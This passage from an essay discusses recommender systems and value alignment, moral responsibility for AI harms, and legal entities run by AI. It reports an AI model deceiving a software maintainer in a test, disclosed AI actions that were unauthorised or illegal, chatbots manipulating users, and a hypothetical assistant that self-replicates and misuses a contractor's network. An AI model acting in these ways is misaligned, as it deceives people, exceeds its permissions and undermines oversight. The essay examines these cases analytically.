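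The two sites are playing a strategic game, and the table lists every choice and every profit. A real regulator wouldn't have such a table and would also have trouble telling a rant from a lesson. If the fine applied to videos labelled as opinion, their makers would use another label. If it depended on viewers' answers, a site could ask for them right after a joke, when viewers might answer more favourably. An auction site, by contrast, can see every bid and who won the item.

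Viewers are harder still to include in such a scheme. Unlike bidders in an auction, they don't choose based on what they expect others to do, and the overall effect depends on how the recommender learns from millions of their choices. A regulator could pay people to watch lessons, but then their choices would no longer show what they liked, and the recommender would learn the wrong thing from them.

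There may also be no agreed outcome to aim for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a result made famous by Kenneth Arrow, that individual preferences alone don't yield a coherent measure of what is best for everyone. Somebody has to judge which values to pursue, and some people will disagree. A company board faces a similar difficulty in the discursive dilemma, but viewers have no board to make the decision.

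### When a system changes the people who judge it

The recommender affects the viewers' answers that were supposed to correct it. Suppose viewers rate each kind of video out of ten, and a month of watching mostly one kind changes their tastes.

| | Average rating of rants | Average rating of lessons |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 6 |
| After a month of rants | 8 | 4 |
| After a month of lessons | 3 | 9 |

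Viewers will come to prefer whichever kind the site shows, and the site can then cite their ratings as proof that it chose well. The site's influence on viewers makes this reasoning circular, whether or not they are part of the system. If they are, the system is evaluating its own choices, but the problem remains if they are outsiders. A tobacco company, for example, can cite its customers' cravings as evidence that they want cigarettes.

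Using the ratings from the start, which slightly favour lessons, would prevent the site from profiting by changing people's tastes, but it would also ignore what people learn. Someone who has never tried to mend a bicycle may not know how much he would enjoy it. And for people who have used such sites since childhood, there may be no earlier ratings.

Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes that people endorse on reflection from those that result from pressure or manipulation. They admit that preferences alone can't show the difference. Some economists, for instance, disregard choices influenced by addiction, but a list of someone's choices doesn't show which ones those are. Identifying them requires a separate idea of what is good for people. Written principles don't fully solve the problem either, because after long conversations with a chat assistant, a user may have accepted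 values that the assistant suggested.

Their best example of an alternative is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. It has two main steps:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer. Some people who began by quoting the Bible ended up caring about whether the girl could consult mentors with more experience of life.
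2. People compare the resulting values and judge whether someone who moved from one to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form a network, from which a program works out which values people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging, but the process is still circular because a language model conducts the interviews and could influence the answers. People who think the process is fair may not have noticed any influence. Edelman and colleagues describe their wider approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

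Work from 2026 puts less weight on finding the right measure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that human values provide no single, fixed target, so political and social institutions have to handle part of alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* also treats alignment as continuing governance, in which people manage misalignment but never solve it for good. For the video site, this could mean an outside body that reviews the choice of target every year, hears from cyclists as well as viewers, and can order a change.

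The members of such a body would watch videos too, so the site would influence their judgement, but a standard can be useful without being free of every influence. Courts accept jurors whose opinions come from parents, teachers and newspapers, but exclude anyone the defendant has bribed. The site could also assign some viewers at random to a feed that ignores watch time. Comparing them with everyone else would show how far the recommender had changed people's tastes, though not which tastes were better.

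### The case for keeping to the model

A model is a definite object, so engineers can give it the same test before and after a change, compare two versions on the same day, and retrain it if it fails. Nobody can run a society twice, with and without a new rule about advertising, to see whether the rule made a difference.

Models can also fail in ways that better management wouldn't prevent. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can learn to manipulate a few gullible users. A firm with honest directors, patient shareholders and no rivals could still train such a chatbot if nobody there knew how to detect the manipulation. Better institutions might pay for better tests, but someone would still have to invent them.

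Wide approaches to alignment can lead people to blame everything at once. If markets, laws, companies and culture all contribute to what a recommender does, it can be unclear who should do what. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that "sociotechnical alignment", a common name for such approaches, may become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance.

The reply is that a wide approach can be as specific as a narrow one. A fine of $3 million a month is a specific proposal, and economists could test it by comparing countries that adopted it with countries that didn't. Testing the model also depends on more than the model, because engineers need to know what counts as passing. If the firm wants watch time, a recommender that maximises watch time passes.

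The best level to work on depends on whether a change would last. The engineers could start by raising w above 8. If viewers are happier and nobody reverses the change, the fault was in the model's reward and nothing wider needs reform. If managers lower w again before the end of the quarter, the company should change how it pays them. If managers keep w high but viewers leave for a rival that shows rants, both sites need a common rule. It seems better to turn to the wider system when narrower fixes keep failing than to start there.

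Its weakness is that some failures leave no time for a second attempt. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people might notice that they had lost influence only after they could no longer regain it. That is a good reason to study the larger system early, but a weaker reason to postpone work on models that can already do harm.

### Does blaming the platform excuse the people?

If a platform is an agent with its own goals, its owners may be tempted to blame it, rather than themselves, for the harm it does. Cristianini and colleagues come close to inviting this defence when they ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to keep fake news off a system it cannot steer.

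A company that can't steer its system can still decide whether to run it. Someone who keeps a tiger can't control everything it does, but we still hold the owner responsible if it gets out. Even if something is an agent, others can be responsible for what it does. A shop assistant is an agent, but her employer may still have to pay if she injures a customer.

Cases may remain in which holding people responsible is not enough. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which has three conditions:

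- Something that can act, but that we don't hold responsible for anything, does harm.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for the harm.
- An ordinary person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create responsibility gaps because their makers can't predict how the machines will behave. List rightly doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers, since they may have known they were releasing something unpredictable. But he thinks a gap could remain even if everyone involved had taken proper care.

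List looks for human responsibility in the same three roles for an AI system as for a company. An operator may enact what the system does, an owner, provider or regulator may authorise it, and a manufacturer or programmer may design the system. At the video site, the staff who run the recommender, the board that approves it and the engineers who chose watch time each have one of these roles.

The roles can be divided between organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer. According to Anthropic's later assessment, internet access was on and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The institute therefore had the enacting role and shared the authorising role with Anthropic, which had designed and provided the model. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In its assessment, Anthropic called the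 model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty, which attributes the fault to the model.

Both organisations explained what had happened, but explaining an incident is not the same as answering for it. Fourie cites other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by August 2026, in which their AI systems took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions. According to Fourie, nobody had attributed these actions to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. This is not clearly a responsibility gap in Himmelreich's sense. In the Mythos 5 case, for example, it is fairly easy to say who built the model and who switched off its safeguards. Where the people with the relevant roles are known, there is still nobody with the authority and the will to make them answer for what happened.

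### Could the machine bear the blame?

List thinks AI systems might one day be fit to bear responsibility themselves, though he warns against concluding this just because it would be convenient. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even if nobody else is. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability.

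According to Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, the standard view is that adult humans can be morally responsible, while animals, robots and collectives can't. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), defends the part about robots. Following the philosopher Alfred Mele, they hold that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to be the way it is. Engineers make a robot what it is, so it would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires even if it could reason about right and wrong as well as we can.

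Others have suggested that people and machines can together form a hybrid agent, with the machine bearing part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either, and they argue that the hybrid can't be responsible as a whole. On their view, YouTube's owner couldn't pass any of the blame to the software. But there may still be no one to hold responsible, because they also accept that the people involved may lack the knowledge and control that responsibility traditionally requires.

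In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares a machine's design to covert manipulation, which excuses the person manipulated. Companies are a difficulty for this argument from history, since founders design them too. But a company is not excused, because its decisions depend on members who can choose freely. Courtenage allows that a machine with a loose enough design might not be excused either.

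On this account, having human users doesn't make a platform responsible. A company's directors can ask whether dumping waste in a river is wrong and vote against it, whereas a viewer who clicks on a rant isn't deciding what the site should do. The system takes in viewers' tastes, but not their judgement about harm in a form that could restrain it.

### Companies run by AI

A court has to know which system acted before it can hold anyone liable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the arrangement.

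Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting each action to a human being. The second, thick identity, is picking out lasting AI agents with coherent goals, so that the law can give them a reason to behave. If a court penalised the wrong agent, the one that did the harm would not be deterred.

Their solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's own only if it carried a secure digital certificate traceable to the owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This would work well for contracts and payments, but it is less clear how it would help the householder, since breaking into a network doesn't require a certificate. Investigators might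 still find out which A-corp had paid for the computing.

The A-corp would pay damages from its own assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would deter the AI systems running it, because they would need money and computing power whatever their goals. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to become more unified over time, because an AI manager would share control only with systems that had the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. This is an unusual account of where a collective agent ends, because the law would draw the boundary before an agent formed inside it.

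The deterrent depends on how much the A-corp owns. Suppose its managers could gain $200,000 from a fraud that does $1 million of damage, with a 50% chance that a court will make the A-corp pay. If it can pay in full, the expected penalty is $500,000, and the fraud isn't worthwhile. If it has only $100,000 left when the court rules, the expected penalty is $50,000, and the fraud is worthwhile. To deter the fraud, the A-corp would need more than $400,000 that it couldn't spend or hide.

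In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) raises a similar worry about making AI systems legal persons. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the people it injured, though the car owns nothing. People could then hide behind what he calls "synthetic fronts". He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require enough money or insurance to cover possible harm. But he accepts that companies could be set up around AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent, which puts him closer to Arbel and colleagues than he first appears. An A-corp with identifiable owners and compulsory insurance would meet much of his objection.

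A-corps would not address Critch's concern. One version of the Production Web begins with automated organisations that own assets and bargain on their own account, which is close to what A-corps would do. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to make A-corps coherent, but it would also favour those that acquired resources fastest, whether or not this was good for people. Having to pay damages would give each A-corp a reason to avoid harm it could be sued for, but would do little about legal harm.
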